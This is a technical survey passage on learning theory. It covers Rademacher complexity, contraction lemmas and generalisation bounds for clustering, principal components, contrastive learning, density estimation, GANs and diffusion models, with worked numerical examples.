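Here N(u) is the size of the smallest cover of the class with root mean square radius u on the sample, c bounds the root mean square of every function, and ε is any positive number below c/2. For a class of VC dimension d, the size of Haussler's covers does not depend on n, and ln N(u) is d times a logarithm of 1/u. The integral is then a constant times √d, so the complexity is of order √(d/n), without the factor ln(en/d). With the constant 12, however, the chained bound is smaller than Massart's only if n is more than 10^21 times d, which is far larger than any realistic sample.

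For real-valued classes, Alon and colleagues construct covers for which ln N(u) is at most the fat-shattering dimension at scale u times a power of ln(1/u), up to a constant. Curves with total variation V have dimension at most 1 + V/u, so the integral is finite and the complexity is of order √(V/n). If the dimension grows like u^(−p) with p > 2, the integral diverges at zero, and the best choice of ε gives a slower rate, n^(−1/p) up to logarithms.

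### The converse relations

A large VC dimension d makes the complexity large on some sample. If the sample consists of d points that the class shatters, each repeated n/d times, the best function is 1 at the points where the plus signs outnumber the minus signs, and the complexity is about 0.4 √(d/n). The worst-case complexity of a class of 0/1 functions is therefore exactly of order √(d/n), and it tends to zero if and only if d is finite.

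The same holds for real-valued functions. If the class γ-shatters n points, then for any choice of signs some function lies at least γ/2 above each point's level where the sign is +1 and at least γ/2 below it elsewhere, so Rad_S is at least γ/2 on those points. An upper bound on the complexity therefore gives a bound on the fat-shattering dimension. Linear functions with ‖w‖ ≤ W and inputs in a ball of radius r have complexity at most Wr/√n. They can γ-shatter n points only if γ/2 ≤ Wr/√n, so n is at most 4W²r²/γ², which is the earlier bound.

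The converse bound, on covering numbers, uses *Gaussian complexity* G, which replaces the signs with standard normal variables. Sudakov's inequality bounds ln N(u) by a constant times nG²/u². Rademacher complexity is at most √(π/2) · G, a standard lemma that Maurer and Pontil (2010) use in *K-Dimensional Coding Schemes in Hilbert Spaces*. Maurer notes that bounding G by Rademacher complexity instead introduces a factor logarithmic in the number of variables.

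For a single distribution P, Rademacher complexity is tied to uniform convergence itself. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) mentions a lower bound that comes from running symmetrisation backwards ("desymmetrization"). For losses between 0 and 1, one version is

E sup |R(h) − R_n(h)| ≥ ½ (Rad_n − 1/√n).

Together with the upper bound, this shows that two-sided uniform convergence holds under P exactly when Rad_n tends to zero. For 0/1 losses, Rad_n therefore tends to zero exactly when Vapnik and Chervonenkis's condition holds, namely that E ln N_n / n tends to zero, where N_n is the number of patterns on the sample.

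However, a small complexity under one P does not imply a small VC dimension. The memorisers, which answer 1 except on a finite list of inputs, have infinite VC dimension. But if P always produces the same input, they can give only two patterns of answers on the sample, and their complexity is about 0.4/√n, or 0.004 for 10,000 examples.

### From predictors to losses

The bounds need the complexity of the losses, but it is usually easier to calculate the complexity of the predictors. The *contraction lemma* connects the two. If the loss on each example changes at most L times as fast as the prediction, then

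Rad_S(losses) ≤ L · Rad_S(predictors).

L is 1 for the hinge loss with labels ±1, and 2 for squared loss when predictions and outputs lie in [0, 1].

The proof, which Maurer credits to Ron Meir and Tong Zhang, replaces one loss at a time. Fix all signs except σ_1, and let A(f) be the rest of the sum for a predictor f. Averaging over σ_1 = ±1 gives half the supremum, over pairs of predictors f and g, of

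A(f) + A(g) + l(f, z_1) − l(g, z_1).

The difference in losses is at most L|f(x_1) − g(x_1)|. We can drop the absolute value, because exchanging f and g leaves A(f) + A(g) unchanged. This leaves the same average with L·f(x_1) in place of the loss. Repeating this for the other examples proves the lemma.

The lemma does not apply to the 0/1 loss of a real-valued score, because that loss jumps at zero. The *ramp loss* solves this problem by using a margin ρ. It is 1 if y⟨w, x⟩ ≤ 0, 0 if y⟨w, x⟩ ≥ ρ, and linear in between. It is never below the 0/1 loss, and its steepest slope is 1/ρ.

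### Linear classifiers in 1,000 dimensions

Suppose we have 10,000 examples whose inputs lie in the unit ball of a 1,000-dimensional space. Half-spaces there have VC dimension 1,001. For outputs of ±1, the growth function and Massart's lemma bound the complexity by

√(2 × 1,001 × ln(10,000e/1,001) / 10,000) ≈ 0.81.

The 0/1 loss is (1 − y h(x))/2, so its Rademacher complexity is half that of the classifiers, and the factor of 2 in the generalisation bound cancels the half. With δ = 0.05, the bound therefore guarantees only that a classifier with no training errors has an error rate of at most 0.83, which is worse than guessing.

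If we allow only hyperplanes through the origin with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, the supremum of ⟨w, (1/n) Σ σ_i x_i⟩ is the length of (1/n) Σ σ_i x_i. By the coin-tossing argument for margins, the mean square of ‖Σ σ_i x_i‖ is at most n, so the complexity of the linear functions is at most 1/√n = 0.01. For a margin of 0.1, the contraction lemma multiplies this bound by 10, so the complexity of the ramp loss is at most 0.1. If a hyperplane separates the training data with this margin, its error rate is at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.012 ≈ 0.21.

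This calculation does not depend on the number of dimensions. For the same margin and sample size, the margin bound that von Luxburg and Schölkopf give came to 0.92, even with its unspecified constant set to 1. As in SRM, the learner must either fix the margin in advance or divide δ among a list of margins. The advantage also depends on the data, since with a margin of 0.01 the ramp loss bound is 1 and the guarantee is again useless.

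Suppose instead that the absolute values of the k weights add up to at most 1 and every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1. A linear function of the weights is largest at a corner of the permitted set, which has 2k corners. Massart's lemma then bounds the Rademacher complexity by √(2 ln(2k)/n). With n = 10,000 examples, this is 0.039 for 1,000 coordinates and 0.054 for a million.

### Predictors with several outputs

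A classifier with K classes usually computes K scores, and its loss depends on all of them. Maurer's vector version of the contraction lemma covers this case. If the loss changes at most L times as fast as the vector of scores f(x) = (f_1(x), …, f_K(x)), then

E sup Σ_i σ_i l(f, z_i) ≤ √2 · L · E sup Σ_i Σ_k σ_ik f_k(x_i),

with a separate random sign σ_ik for every example and every score. Suppose the scores are linear, the squares of all the weights add up to at most W², and the inputs have length at most r. The complexity of the losses is then at most √2 · LWr √(K/n). With 10 classes, 10,000 examples and L = W = r = 1, this is 0.045.

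Earlier authors had switched to Gaussian complexity and used Slepian's inequality, a deeper result about Gaussian processes. Maurer's proof extends the argument for a single output. Maurer's inequality also applies to the k-means loss, which is a function of the vector of squared distances to the k centres.

Maurer shows that no constant makes the inequality hold in general if its right-hand side is replaced by E sup ‖Σ σ_i f(x_i)‖, which uses one sign per example and would often be easier to bound. For a counterexample, let the class contain every function that sends the i-th point to either e_i or −e_i, where the e_i are perpendicular unit vectors. The length of Σ σ_i f(x_i) is always √n. But the loss that returns the largest coordinate of f(x_i), or 0 if none is positive, can produce every 0/1 pattern, so the left-hand side is n/2.

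### Local Rademacher complexity

The bound with Rad_n can't give a rate faster than 1/√n. In *Local Rademacher complexities*, Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005) point out that this is sometimes slower than necessary, because the supremum runs over the whole class, while ERM usually returns a hypothesis close to the best one. *Local Rademacher complexity* takes the supremum over only part of the class, such as the hypotheses with small risk or small variance. Bartlett and colleagues compute it from the data, using functions with small empirical error.

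The method extends the argument that gave regression its fast rate. It uses the *excess loss* l(h, z) − l(h*, z), where h* is the best hypothesis, and assumes that the mean square of this loss is at most a constant α times the excess risk. Among hypotheses with excess risk at most r, Massart's lemma for a cover of N functions then gives fluctuations of order √(αr ln N / n). As before, the excess risk of ERM cannot exceed the fluctuation, so if the excess risk is at most r, it is also at most of order √(αr ln N / n).

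We can repeat this. If α ln N / n = 0.01 and we ignore constants, then starting from r = 1 the successive bounds are 0.1, 0.032, 0.018 and 0.013, approaching 0.01. In general the bounds approach α ln N / n, which is 1/n up to a logarithmic factor if N grows only like a power of n, as it does for classes with finite VC dimension or pseudo-dimension.

This argument requires both the condition on the mean square and the small cover. The mean-square condition holds with α = 1 in classification if h* makes no errors, and with α = 4 for squared loss on a convex class with predictions and outputs in [0, 1]. It fails for classification with nearly balanced labels. Curves of bounded variation satisfy it under squared loss but need larger covers, so their rate is slower than 1/n.

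*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) sketches a proof for bounded losses. The proof replaces McDiarmid's inequality, whose confidence term is itself of order 1/√n, with one by Olivier Bousquet that takes the variance into account. The paper stresses that Bousquet's inequality is not enough without the condition on the mean square and the restriction to part of the class.

Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, formalised a local analysis of least squares in about 30,000 lines of Lean 4. They designed the proof strategies, and the AI system Claude Code wrote the formal proofs, in about 500 hours of supervised work. Their results include the sharp rates for linear regression that an analysis of the whole class does not give.

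### Limits of the measure

A problem is learnable only if one rate holds for all distributions, so Rademacher complexity under a single distribution P cannot show that it is learnable. For that we need the worst case over P, which the VC or fat-shattering dimension controls. For a learner with one particular data set, this dependence on P is an advantage, as the example of memorisers with identical inputs shows.

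Computing Rad_S can be infeasible. For classifiers, finding the supremum for one draw of the signs means finding the rule with the fewest errors on random labels. *Mathematics of Data Science* describes this kind of minimisation as computationally infeasible in general, even for linear classifiers. Averaging over all 2^n sign vectors is less of a problem, since one draw is usually accurate to within a few hundredths when n = 10,000. An approximate search may miss the best rule and so underestimate the complexity, which would make the resulting guarantee invalid. Linear functions with bounded weights avoid the difficulty because their supremum has a formula.

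Rademacher complexity is also still a worst-case measure over the class. When inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the correct label is always 1, ERM cannot choose a bad function from the memorisers. But the memorisers' losses produce every pattern on the sample, so their complexity is ½ and the bound adds 1 to the empirical risk, which makes it uninformative. The bound is also uninformative for large neural networks that can fit random labels, regardless of how training behaves on real labels.

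## What does capacity guarantee for clustering, principal components and learned representations?

Unsupervised methods have no labels to predict, so many score a hypothesis by how well it reconstructs the data from a short description. Maurer and Pontil write several of these methods as one ERM problem and bound their generalisation gaps together.

### One loss for four methods

Let the data x lie in the unit ball of a space with any number of dimensions, even infinitely many. Each method describes x by a *code* y, a list of k numbers from a fixed set Y of permitted codes. A linear map T with columns t_1, …, t_k turns the code back into a point, Ty = y_1t_1 + … + y_kt_k. The hypothesis is T, and its loss on x is the squared error of the best reconstruction:

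l(T, x) = min ‖x − Ty‖², with y in Y.

The methods differ only in the codes and columns they allow. In k-means, a code has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so every reconstruction is one of the columns, which are the cluster centres. Principal component analysis allows any code but requires perpendicular columns of length 1. *Non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF) only adds components and never subtracts them, so its codes have no negative entries. *Sparse coding* looks for codes with few non-zero entries, which it encourages by limiting the sum of the entries' absolute values.

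For example, take the point (0.8, −0.4) in the plane and let the columns of T be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Principal components reconstruct the point exactly. The best reconstruction from sparse coding is (0.7, −0.3), with a loss of 0.02. NMF cannot produce the negative coordinate, so it returns (0.8, 0), with a loss of 0.16. The nearest centre in k-means is (1, 0), with a loss of 0.20.

The last column of the table gives Maurer and Pontil's bound on the generalisation gap for k = 10, a million examples and δ = 0.05.

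| Method | Codes | Columns of T | Largest loss | Order of the bound | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | one entry is 1, the rest are 0 | length at most 1 | 4 | k/√n | 0.080 |
| Principal components | all | perpendicular, length 1 | 1 | √(k/n) | 0.008 |
| NMF | no negative entries | length 1, no angle above 90° | 1 | k√k/√n, up to a logarithm | 0.47 |
| Sparse coding | absolute values add up to at most 1 | length at most 1 | 1 | k/√n, up to a logarithm | 0.16 |

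The bounds for NMF and sparse coding come from splitting T into a k × k matrix followed by a map that preserves lengths. The matrices have k² entries, so the logarithm of the size of a finite cover is of order k² ln n, which contributes a term of order k√(ln n/n) to the bound. The length-preserving maps contribute k/√n times the maximum length of a reconstruction, which is at most 1 for sparse coding but can reach √k for NMF. With 10,000 examples instead of a million, the NMF bound is 4.6, which is useless because no loss exceeds 1.

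If the data have only d coordinates, covering the possible maps T directly can give a tighter bound. Liu, Tao and Xu (2016), in *Dimensionality-Dependent Generalization Bounds for k-Dimensional Coding Schemes*, show that the gap is at most of order √(dk ln(dkn)/n) for all these methods. Ignoring constants, this improves on Maurer and Pontil's bound for NMF when d ln d is at most k². With ten components, the improvement holds up to about 29 coordinates, far fewer than the number of pixels in a typical image. They also give a version in which the leading term shrinks with the empirical risk, much as in Vapnik's bound for bounded losses.

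### The proof for k-means

The k-means loss min_j ‖x − c_j‖² is awkward because of the minimum over centres c_1, …, c_k. Maurer removes it as follows.

1. If we move the centres, the minimum changes by no more than the largest change in any of the k squared distances. This is at most the length of the vector of all k changes, so the vector contraction lemma applies with L = 1.
2. We therefore only have to bound the average of sup Σ_i Σ_j σ_ij ‖x_i − c_j‖², with one random sign σ_ij per example and centre, and multiply it by √2.
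3. Each squared distance equals ‖x_i‖² − 2⟨x_i, c_j⟩ + ‖c_j‖². The first part does not depend on the centres and averages to zero.
4. The centres no longer interact, so we can bound the sum for one centre and multiply by k. The inner products contribute at most 2‖Σ_i σ_ij x_i‖, whose mean is at most 2√n by the coin-tossing argument, and the last part contributes at most √n.

The total is 3k√n, so the Rademacher complexity of the loss class is at most 3√2 k/√n. The generalisation bound doubles this to about 8.5 k/√n. Maurer and Pontil's earlier proof has the same outline but uses Gaussian complexity and Slepian's inequality, which gives the slightly better constant √(18π) ≈ 7.5. With probability at least 1 − δ, all sets of k centres in the unit ball satisfy

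R(h) ≤ R_n(h) + √(18π) · k/√n + √(8 ln(1/δ)/n).

For k = 10 and δ = 0.05, the two added terms come to 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.80 with 10,000 examples, and to 0.08 with a million. Although the losses can be as large as 4, putting every centre at the origin already guarantees a risk of at most 1, so the bound for 10,000 examples gives very little information.

The number of coordinates does not appear in the bound, so the bound also covers *kernel k-means*. This method can find clusters with curved boundaries because it first maps the data into a space with very many dimensions, as a support vector machine does.

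### Why principal components are easier

For principal components, the best code has a formula, y_j = ⟨x, t_j⟩, so the minimum disappears from the loss. If P is the projection onto the columns of T, Pythagoras's theorem gives

l(T, x) = ‖x‖² − ‖Px‖².

The first term is the same for every hypothesis. The second is quadratic in x but linear in the entries of P, since it is the sum of all entries of P multiplied by the corresponding entries x_a x_b of the matrix xxᵀ. We can therefore treat the class like linear functions with bounded weights. The weight vector is P, whose length (the root of the sum of its squared entries) is √k, and the inputs are the matrices xxᵀ, whose length is at most 1. The Rademacher complexity is at most √(k/n), and the gap is at most

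2√(k/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With k = 10 and 10,000 examples, this is 0.076. Maurer and Pontil's general theorem gives 1.58 for the same problem, because it covers arbitrary sets of codes and must control the inner minimisation.

### From k to √k

Gérard Biau, Luc Devroye and Gábor Lugosi proved a rate of order k/√n for k-means in 2008. The best known lower bound, from 1998, is of order √(k^(1−4/d)/n) for data in d dimensions, which approaches √(k/n) as d grows. In 2010 Maurer and Pontil wrote that nobody knew which of the two rates was right.

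The k in the upper bound comes from adding up the complexities of k separate centres. Liu, Ding and Wang (2020), in *Nearly Optimal Clustering Risk Bounds for Kernel K-Means*, use the stronger fact that the minimum changes by at most the largest change in any one distance. This gives √k times the complexity for a single centre, up to logarithms, and hence an excess risk of order √(k/n). They also show that this √k is unavoidable for the Rademacher complexity, using an example in which the jth centre is at either e_j or −e_j, where e_1, …, e_k are perpendicular unit vectors, and the sample contains n/k copies of each e_j. The loss on the copies of e_j is 0 if the jth centre is at e_j and 2 if it is at −e_j, wherever the other centres are. Each centre can therefore be chosen separately to fit the random signs in its own group. Each of the k groups contributes about √(n/k), so the total is of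 order √(kn).

Appert and Catoni (2021), in *New Bounds for K-Means and Information K-Means*, credit two other groups with earlier proofs of the √(k/n) rate, and give explicit constants. For data in the unit ball, their bound on the expected excess risk of ERM is

16 ln(n/k) · √(k ln k / n).

In practice, the older bound is often smaller. Biau and colleagues bound the same quantity by 12k/√n, according to *A notion of stability for k-means clustering* (Le Gouic and Paris, 2018). For ten centres and a million examples, this is 0.12, while Appert and Catoni's bound is 0.88. At that sample size, Appert and Catoni's bound is smaller only above about 620 centres, where both bounds are far above 1. Its better dependence on k therefore helps only when both k and n are very large. *Feature Incremental Clustering with Generalization Bounds* (2026) derives a bound of the same order for k-means and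 extends it to data that gain new features over time.

### When the rate is close to 1/n

All these rates contain a factor of 1/√n because they must hold for the worst distribution. Suppose the data consist of two pairs of points, far apart from each other, and k = 3. One pair has to share a centre, and the best choice is the less probable pair. If the pairs have probabilities ½ + ε and ½ − ε, with ε about 1/√n, the more probable pair will often have fewer observations in the sample, and so be chosen by mistake. The mistake adds 2εs² to the risk, where s is half the distance between the points of a pair, so the excess risk is of order s²/√n. For a fixed ε, however, the mistake becomes exponentially rare once n is much larger than 1/ε².

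Clément Levrard's 2015 margin condition rules out such difficulties. It limits how much probability lies close to the boundaries between the best clusters, so moving the centres slightly reassigns few points. Let B be the smallest distance between two of the best centres, and p the probability of the smallest cluster. In Le Gouic and Paris's statement of the condition for data in the unit ball, the probability that a point lies within t of a boundary must be at most Bpt/128 for all small t. The excess risk of ERM is then at most C(k + ln(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ, where C depends on the distribution.

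The condition is strict. For two equally likely clusters with centres 1 apart, at most 0.04% of the data may lie within 0.1 of the boundary. Liu, Ding and Wang list other sufficient conditions, such as a distribution on finitely many points or a smooth density with a unique best set of centres, but note that such conditions are generally hard to verify.

### Unbounded data

The bounds so far assume that the data lie in a ball. Høgsgaard and Paudice drop this assumption by using the median of means and dividing each loss by a measure of scale. For a set h of k centres, their normalised loss is

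2 l(h, x) / (σ² + R(h)),

where σ² is the mean squared distance of x from its own mean. Multiplying all the data by 1,000 leaves it unchanged, and centres far from the data no longer have enormous losses. If the normalised losses have variance at most v, the number of examples needed for an accuracy of ε is of order

(v/ε²) · (dk ln k ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)).

The guarantee is relative. The true risk equals the median of means up to an error of εσ²/2 and a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

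An earlier result for the ordinary average requires a finite fourth moment, and its whole expression is multiplied by an extra factor of 1/δ, which is 1,000 when δ = 0.001. The new result improves on this only in theory, since it requires about 780 million blocks of data at δ = 0.05. It also depends on d, unlike the bounds for data in a ball.

Appert and Catoni instead replace the squared distance r² to the nearest centre with the loss 2s²(1 − exp(−r²/(2s²))), for a chosen scale s. This loss is close to r² for nearby points but never exceeds 2s², so one distant outlier can't dominate the average, and their guarantee needs no assumption about the tails of the distribution. But the guarantee applies to a different objective, in which points much further than s from every centre have little effect on where the centres are placed.

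### Missing values

In a survey or a medical database, many entries of x may be missing. A common version of k-means then measures distances on the observed coordinates only. This fits the general setting if an example z consists of x and a list of which coordinates are observed. *Statistical Properties of k-Means Clustering for Data Missing Completely at Random* (Guan, 2026) bounds the generalisation gap by a term of order k√d/√n. The bound holds regardless of why entries are missing, even if large values are more likely to be missing.

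But the centres that minimise this risk may not be the ones that k-means would find on complete data. Suppose there are two clusters around (0, 0) and (m, 0), and values go missing at random, so that for some points we see only the second coordinate, which carries no information about the cluster. If we move one centre up and the other down by a small amount a, each of these points is assigned to the closer one, which reduces its loss roughly in proportion to a. The loss on completely observed points rises by only about a². The best centres for the incomplete data are therefore displaced however large m is. In Guan's simulations with 10,000 points, the error in the centres persisted at m = 10, while k-means on the complete data recovered the true centres from about m = 4.

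Guan proves that the centres converge to the right ones if the clusters are far enough apart in every coordinate. For k equally likely clusters of radius β in d dimensions, with each value observed with probability q, a separation of more than (4√(k/q^d) + 2)β is enough. For two clusters in the plane, this is 7.7β with complete data and 13.3β with half the values missing. In ten dimensions with half the values missing, it is 183β. The simulations suggest that smaller separations often suffice, but if two centres agree in one coordinate, no separation in the others helps.

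### Contrastive learning

Instead of reconstructing x, *contrastive learning* trains a representation f, usually a neural network that maps x to a vector, by comparing examples. Each comparison uses an anchor x, a positive example x⁺ that should be similar to it, and m negative examples x_1⁻, …, x_m⁻ that should not. A common loss is

ln(1 + Σ_i exp(−⟨f(x), f(x⁺) − f(x_i⁻)⟩)).

With one negative, if f(x) has inner product 0.9 with the positive and 0.1 with the negative, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−0.8)) ≈ 0.37. Swapping the two values raises the loss to 1.17.

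If the tuples (x, x⁺, x_1⁻, …, x_m⁻) were drawn independently, as early analyses assumed, we could treat each one as a single example z and apply the usual bounds. When the data have class labels, however, practitioners usually build the tuples from one labelled collection, taking the positive from the anchor's class and the negatives from other classes. With 1,000 pictures in ten equal classes and one negative per tuple, there are 1000 × 99 × 900 ≈ 89 million possible triples. Each picture occurs in 267,300 of them, and a set of triples in which no two share a picture can contain at most 333. The terms of the average over all tuples are therefore far from independent, as with the pairs in ranking.

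The classes cause a further problem, because a rare class supplies few anchors and positives. An analysis from 2025 estimated the risk of each class separately and required all these estimates to be accurate, so the number of labelled examples had to grow like 1/ρ, where ρ is the probability of the rarest class. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning*, observe that a rare class also contributes little to the total risk, so a poor estimate for it does little harm. If no class has a probability above ½ and n is at least of order m², they bound the gap by an expression of order

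C · √(max(m, M)/n),

where M is the number of classes and C is a capacity term, Dudley's entropy integral for the loss class. With 1,000 classes, of which the rarest has a probability of one in a million, this replaces a factor of 1,000,000 in the sample size by 1,000.

An indirect estimate reduces the dependence on M further. It draws negatives from all classes, including the anchor's own, and then corrects for collisions, which are negatives from the anchor's class. Let τ be the probability that at least one of the m negatives collides. The estimate takes the average loss on tuples drawn this way, subtracts τ times the average loss on tuples with a forced collision, and divides the result by 1 − τ. The capacity term in the bound is then of order C√(m/n)/(1 − τ), and M appears only in terms that do not involve C. For five negatives, 1 − τ is 0.995 with 1,000 equal classes and 0.59 with ten,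 so the method suits problems with many classes. The corrected quantity is close to the original risk when τ is small, but the two are not equal in general.

For a neural network with W parameters and L layers, C is of order √(WL), up to logarithmic factors. A network with a million parameters and ten layers, trained with five negatives, would therefore need well over 50 million labelled examples for the bound to be informative.

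Even a tight bound would apply only to the contrastive loss, but users mostly want the representation for another task, such as classification. Nong and Ledent trained small convolutional networks with both estimates and then fitted classifiers to the representations. With five negatives, on an imbalanced selection of handwritten digits (MNIST), the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.99 with the new estimate and 0.42 with the old one. On an imbalanced selection of small photographs (CIFAR-10), it was 0.64 with both, so the difference in the bounds does not predict how much a later task will benefit.

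### What a small gap leaves open

A uniform bound applies to whatever centres an algorithm returns, good or bad. Finding the centres with the smallest empirical risk is NP-hard in general. The usual method, Lloyd's algorithm, alternates between assigning points to their nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points, and it can stop at poor centres. Suppose the data take four equally likely values, (±0.9, ±0.1). With centres at (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), neither step changes anything, and the loss is 0.81. The centres (0.9, 0) and (−0.9, 0) have a loss of 0.01. The bound on the gap correctly implies that both losses will carry over to new data. Liu, Ding and Wang's bound on the excess risk accounts for the poor centres by adding the difference between the algorithm's empirical risk and the smallest possible empirical risk, here about 0.80.

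Approximations that save computation do not always reduce accuracy. Kernel k-means on a million points involves a table of 10^12 inner products. Liu, Ding and Wang prove that a random selection of order √(nk) reference points preserves the √(k/n) rate, provided the resulting smaller problem is minimised exactly. For a million points and k = 10, that is about 3,200 reference points, ignoring constants.

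The bounds also take k as given. The lowest achievable risk never rises as k increases, so a low risk is not evidence that k is right. We could choose k by SRM, with 7.5k/√n as the penalty, but the chosen k would reflect how finely the sample allows us to summarise the data, not how many groups the data contain. Suppose the data are uniform on [0, 1] and so have no groups. The best k centres divide the interval into k equal parts and have a risk of 1/(12k²). Minimising the sum of this risk and the penalty gives k = 3 for a million examples and k = 28 for 10^12, and k keeps growing with n.

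A low excess risk does not guarantee that the clusters resemble the best ones. For points spread uniformly over a disc and k = 2, rotating the best pair of centres about the middle of the disc leaves the risk unchanged, so two samples may give very different clusters. Le Gouic and Paris show that a low excess risk can still leave points in the wrong cluster when the best centres are unique. In their example, the data are uniform on a rectangle of width 2 and height 1, and the best centres are (−½, 0) and (½, 0). Moving one centre up and the other down by a small ε raises the risk by only 5ε²/6, but about ε/4 of the points change clusters. For ε = 0.01, the excess risk is less than 0.0001, while about 0.25% of the points are in the wrong cluster.

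Excess risk provably controls the clustering if the data lie away from the boundaries between clusters. Suppose that, for some λ > 0, every point could move away from its centre by λ times its present distance and still belong to the same cluster, and that the best centres are unique for P and for all distributions sufficiently close to it. Then the mean squared distance between the centre that a learner assigns to a random point and the centre that the best clustering assigns to it is at most (1 + 1/λ) times the learner's excess risk. This factor is 3 for λ = 0.5 and 101 for λ = 0.01.

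## What does capacity guarantee for density estimation, generative models and language models?

A generative model is a probability distribution from which we can draw new examples, such as images or sentences. Training one is a form of density estimation, usually with the loss l(h, z) = −ln h(z), whose risk is the entropy of P plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to h. If the true density p is in the class, it has the lowest risk, as Vapnik notes, and the entropy cancels in the excess risk:

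R(h) − R(p) = E ln( p(z)/h(z) ) = KL(p ‖ h).

If p is not in the class, the excess risk is the divergence of h minus the smallest divergence in the class. For a fair coin, a candidate that gives heads a probability of 0.4 has an excess risk of 0.020 *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). A candidate that gives heads a probability of zero has infinite excess risk.

This loss has no upper or lower bound. It is very large where h is close to zero and very negative where h has a high peak.

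### A mixture that collapses onto one data point

Let N(m, s²) be the normal density with mean m and variance s². Suppose the class contains all mixtures ½N(a, 1) + ½N(m, s²), and we draw 100 points from the standard normal distribution. The true density is in the class (a = m = 0, s = 1), and its risk is 1.42. Assume its empirical risk is also 1.42.

Now keep a = 0, put m exactly on the first data point and let s shrink. The density at that point is at least 1/(2s√(2π)), which grows without limit. At the other 99 points, the first component keeps the density at half its true value or more, which costs at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per point. The empirical risk is therefore at most about

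2.11 + (ln s)/100,

which tends to minus infinity. On new data the narrow component almost never helps, so the risk stays near 2.11. ERM has no solution here, and chasing a lower empirical risk can lead anywhere. Even with a = 1,000, where the first component fits none of the data, a narrow enough peak makes the empirical risk as low as we like.

With equal weights, the collapsed mixture beats the true density only when s is below about 10^(−30). If the learner also chooses the weights, the problem matters in practice, because a peak with weight 0.01 and s = 0.003 beats the true density at any data point.

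The region where such a mixture exceeds a given level consists of at most two intervals, so Vapnik's VC dimension for the losses is at most 4. The failure therefore comes entirely from the unbounded loss rather than from the richness of the class.

### The usual remedies

The simplest remedy is to bound the densities. Suppose all data lie between −5 and 5. Requiring s ≥ 0.01 keeps the density below about 20, so no loss is below −3.0. Mixing each candidate with a uniform density of weight 0.00001 keeps the density above 0.000001, so no loss is above 13.8. With B = 16.8 and d = 4, the additive form of Vapnik's bound limits the gap to about 1.1 nats for 10,000 examples and 0.13 for a million. The lower limit on s excludes any true density with a sharper peak, so choosing that limit requires some knowledge of P.

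Wing Hung Wong and Xiaotong Shen's 1995 analysis replaces these hard limits with an entropy condition. It covers the class with *brackets*, pairs of functions chosen so that each density lies between the two members of some pair. The width of a bracket is the Hellinger distance between its two functions, which compares square roots and so gives high peaks less influence. If the logarithm of the number of brackets of width ε is at most of order nε², the squared Hellinger distance between the maximum-likelihood density and the true one is of order ε². The unrestricted mixtures fail this condition. A function that lies above arbitrarily narrow peaks at the same place has infinite area under it, so no finite number of brackets can cover the class.

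### Total variation and Yatracos sets

Total variation distance, the largest difference |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A, avoids the logarithm, but it may not shrink as the sample grows. Wang and Lim (2025), in *Glivenko-Cantelli for f-divergence*, give an example where P is a normal distribution and A is the set of n sample points. A has observed frequency 1 and probability 0, so the distance between the empirical distribution and P is 1 for every n. If we allow only events from a class with finite VC dimension, the largest difference tends to zero as n grows.

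Luc Devroye and Gábor Lugosi's method uses the events that matter for choosing between candidates. For each pair g and h in the class, the *Yatracos set* is the region where g(z) > h(z). The learner picks the candidate ĥ that minimises the largest difference, over all these sets, between the candidate's probability and the observed frequency. Let Δ be the largest difference between the observed frequency and the true probability over the same sets, and let h* be the best candidate.

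1. The total variation distance between two candidates is the difference in their probabilities for their own Yatracos set. The distance between ĥ and h* is therefore at most the largest difference between ĥ and the frequencies, plus the largest difference between h* and the frequencies.
2. The first of these is no larger than the second, because the learner chose ĥ to minimise it.
3. The second is at most TV(h*, P) + Δ.

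Adding the distance from h* to P gives

TV(ĥ, P) ≤ 3 · TV(h*, P) + 2Δ.

If the Yatracos sets have VC dimension d, Δ is of order √(d/n). For normal densities on a line, the sets are intervals, half-lines and their complements, so d = 3. For mixtures of two normal densities, d is at most 7, because the difference between two such mixtures is a weighted sum of four normal densities, which crosses zero at most six times.

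The collapsed mixture does badly under this method, even without a bound on the variance. Its Yatracos sets include a tiny interval around the first data point. The mixture gives this interval a probability of about ½, while the observed frequency is 1/100.

A small total variation distance is a weaker guarantee than a small KL divergence, since a candidate that gives zero probability to a rare event can be close in total variation but not in KL divergence. The search over pairs of candidates can also take a lot of computation. A finite d is sufficient for learnability but not necessary, and no dimension of this kind determines which classes of distributions are learnable.

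### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network also compares distributions through a limited set of tests, but it learns which test to apply. A *generator* network produces examples, and a *discriminator* network f gives each example a score between 0 and 1. In a simple version, the generator's distribution Q is trained to minimise

d_F(P, Q) = sup |E_P f(z) − E_Q f(z)|,

where the supremum runs over the class F of discriminators. If F contains every function, this is the total variation distance, and a sample never gets close to a continuous P. If F contains only the average brightness of an image, a small sample is enough, but a small distance shows only that the average brightness is right.

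In 2017 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed that the capacity of the discriminator controls both effects. The distance between P and a sample from it is the largest generalisation gap over F. For discriminators with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, F has at most 2^16,000 members, and by the finite-class bound some list of about 555,000 images has a distance of at most 0.1 from P. A generator that only picks images from this list, which could be the training set, therefore also has a distance of at most 0.1, even if P produces vastly more distinct images. With a million weights, the sample size for the guarantee and the length of such a list both rise to about 550 million images. A small distance is therefore not evidence that a generator produces more variety than such a list contains, or that it produces any new images.

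### Why an exact diffusion model reproduces its training data

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. During training, we shrink the pixel values of an image z and add noise to get x = e^(−t) z + √Δ_t ξ, where ξ is standard normal noise and Δ_t = 1 − e^(−2t). The network receives x and t and predicts ξ, with squared error as the loss. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise at large t and works back to t = 0.

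The prediction with the smallest squared error is a conditional mean. Under the empirical distribution, the clean image must be one of the n training images, so the exact minimiser of the empirical risk estimates it as a weighted average of them. The weight of z_i is proportional to

exp( −‖x − e^(−t) z_i‖² / (2Δ_t) ).

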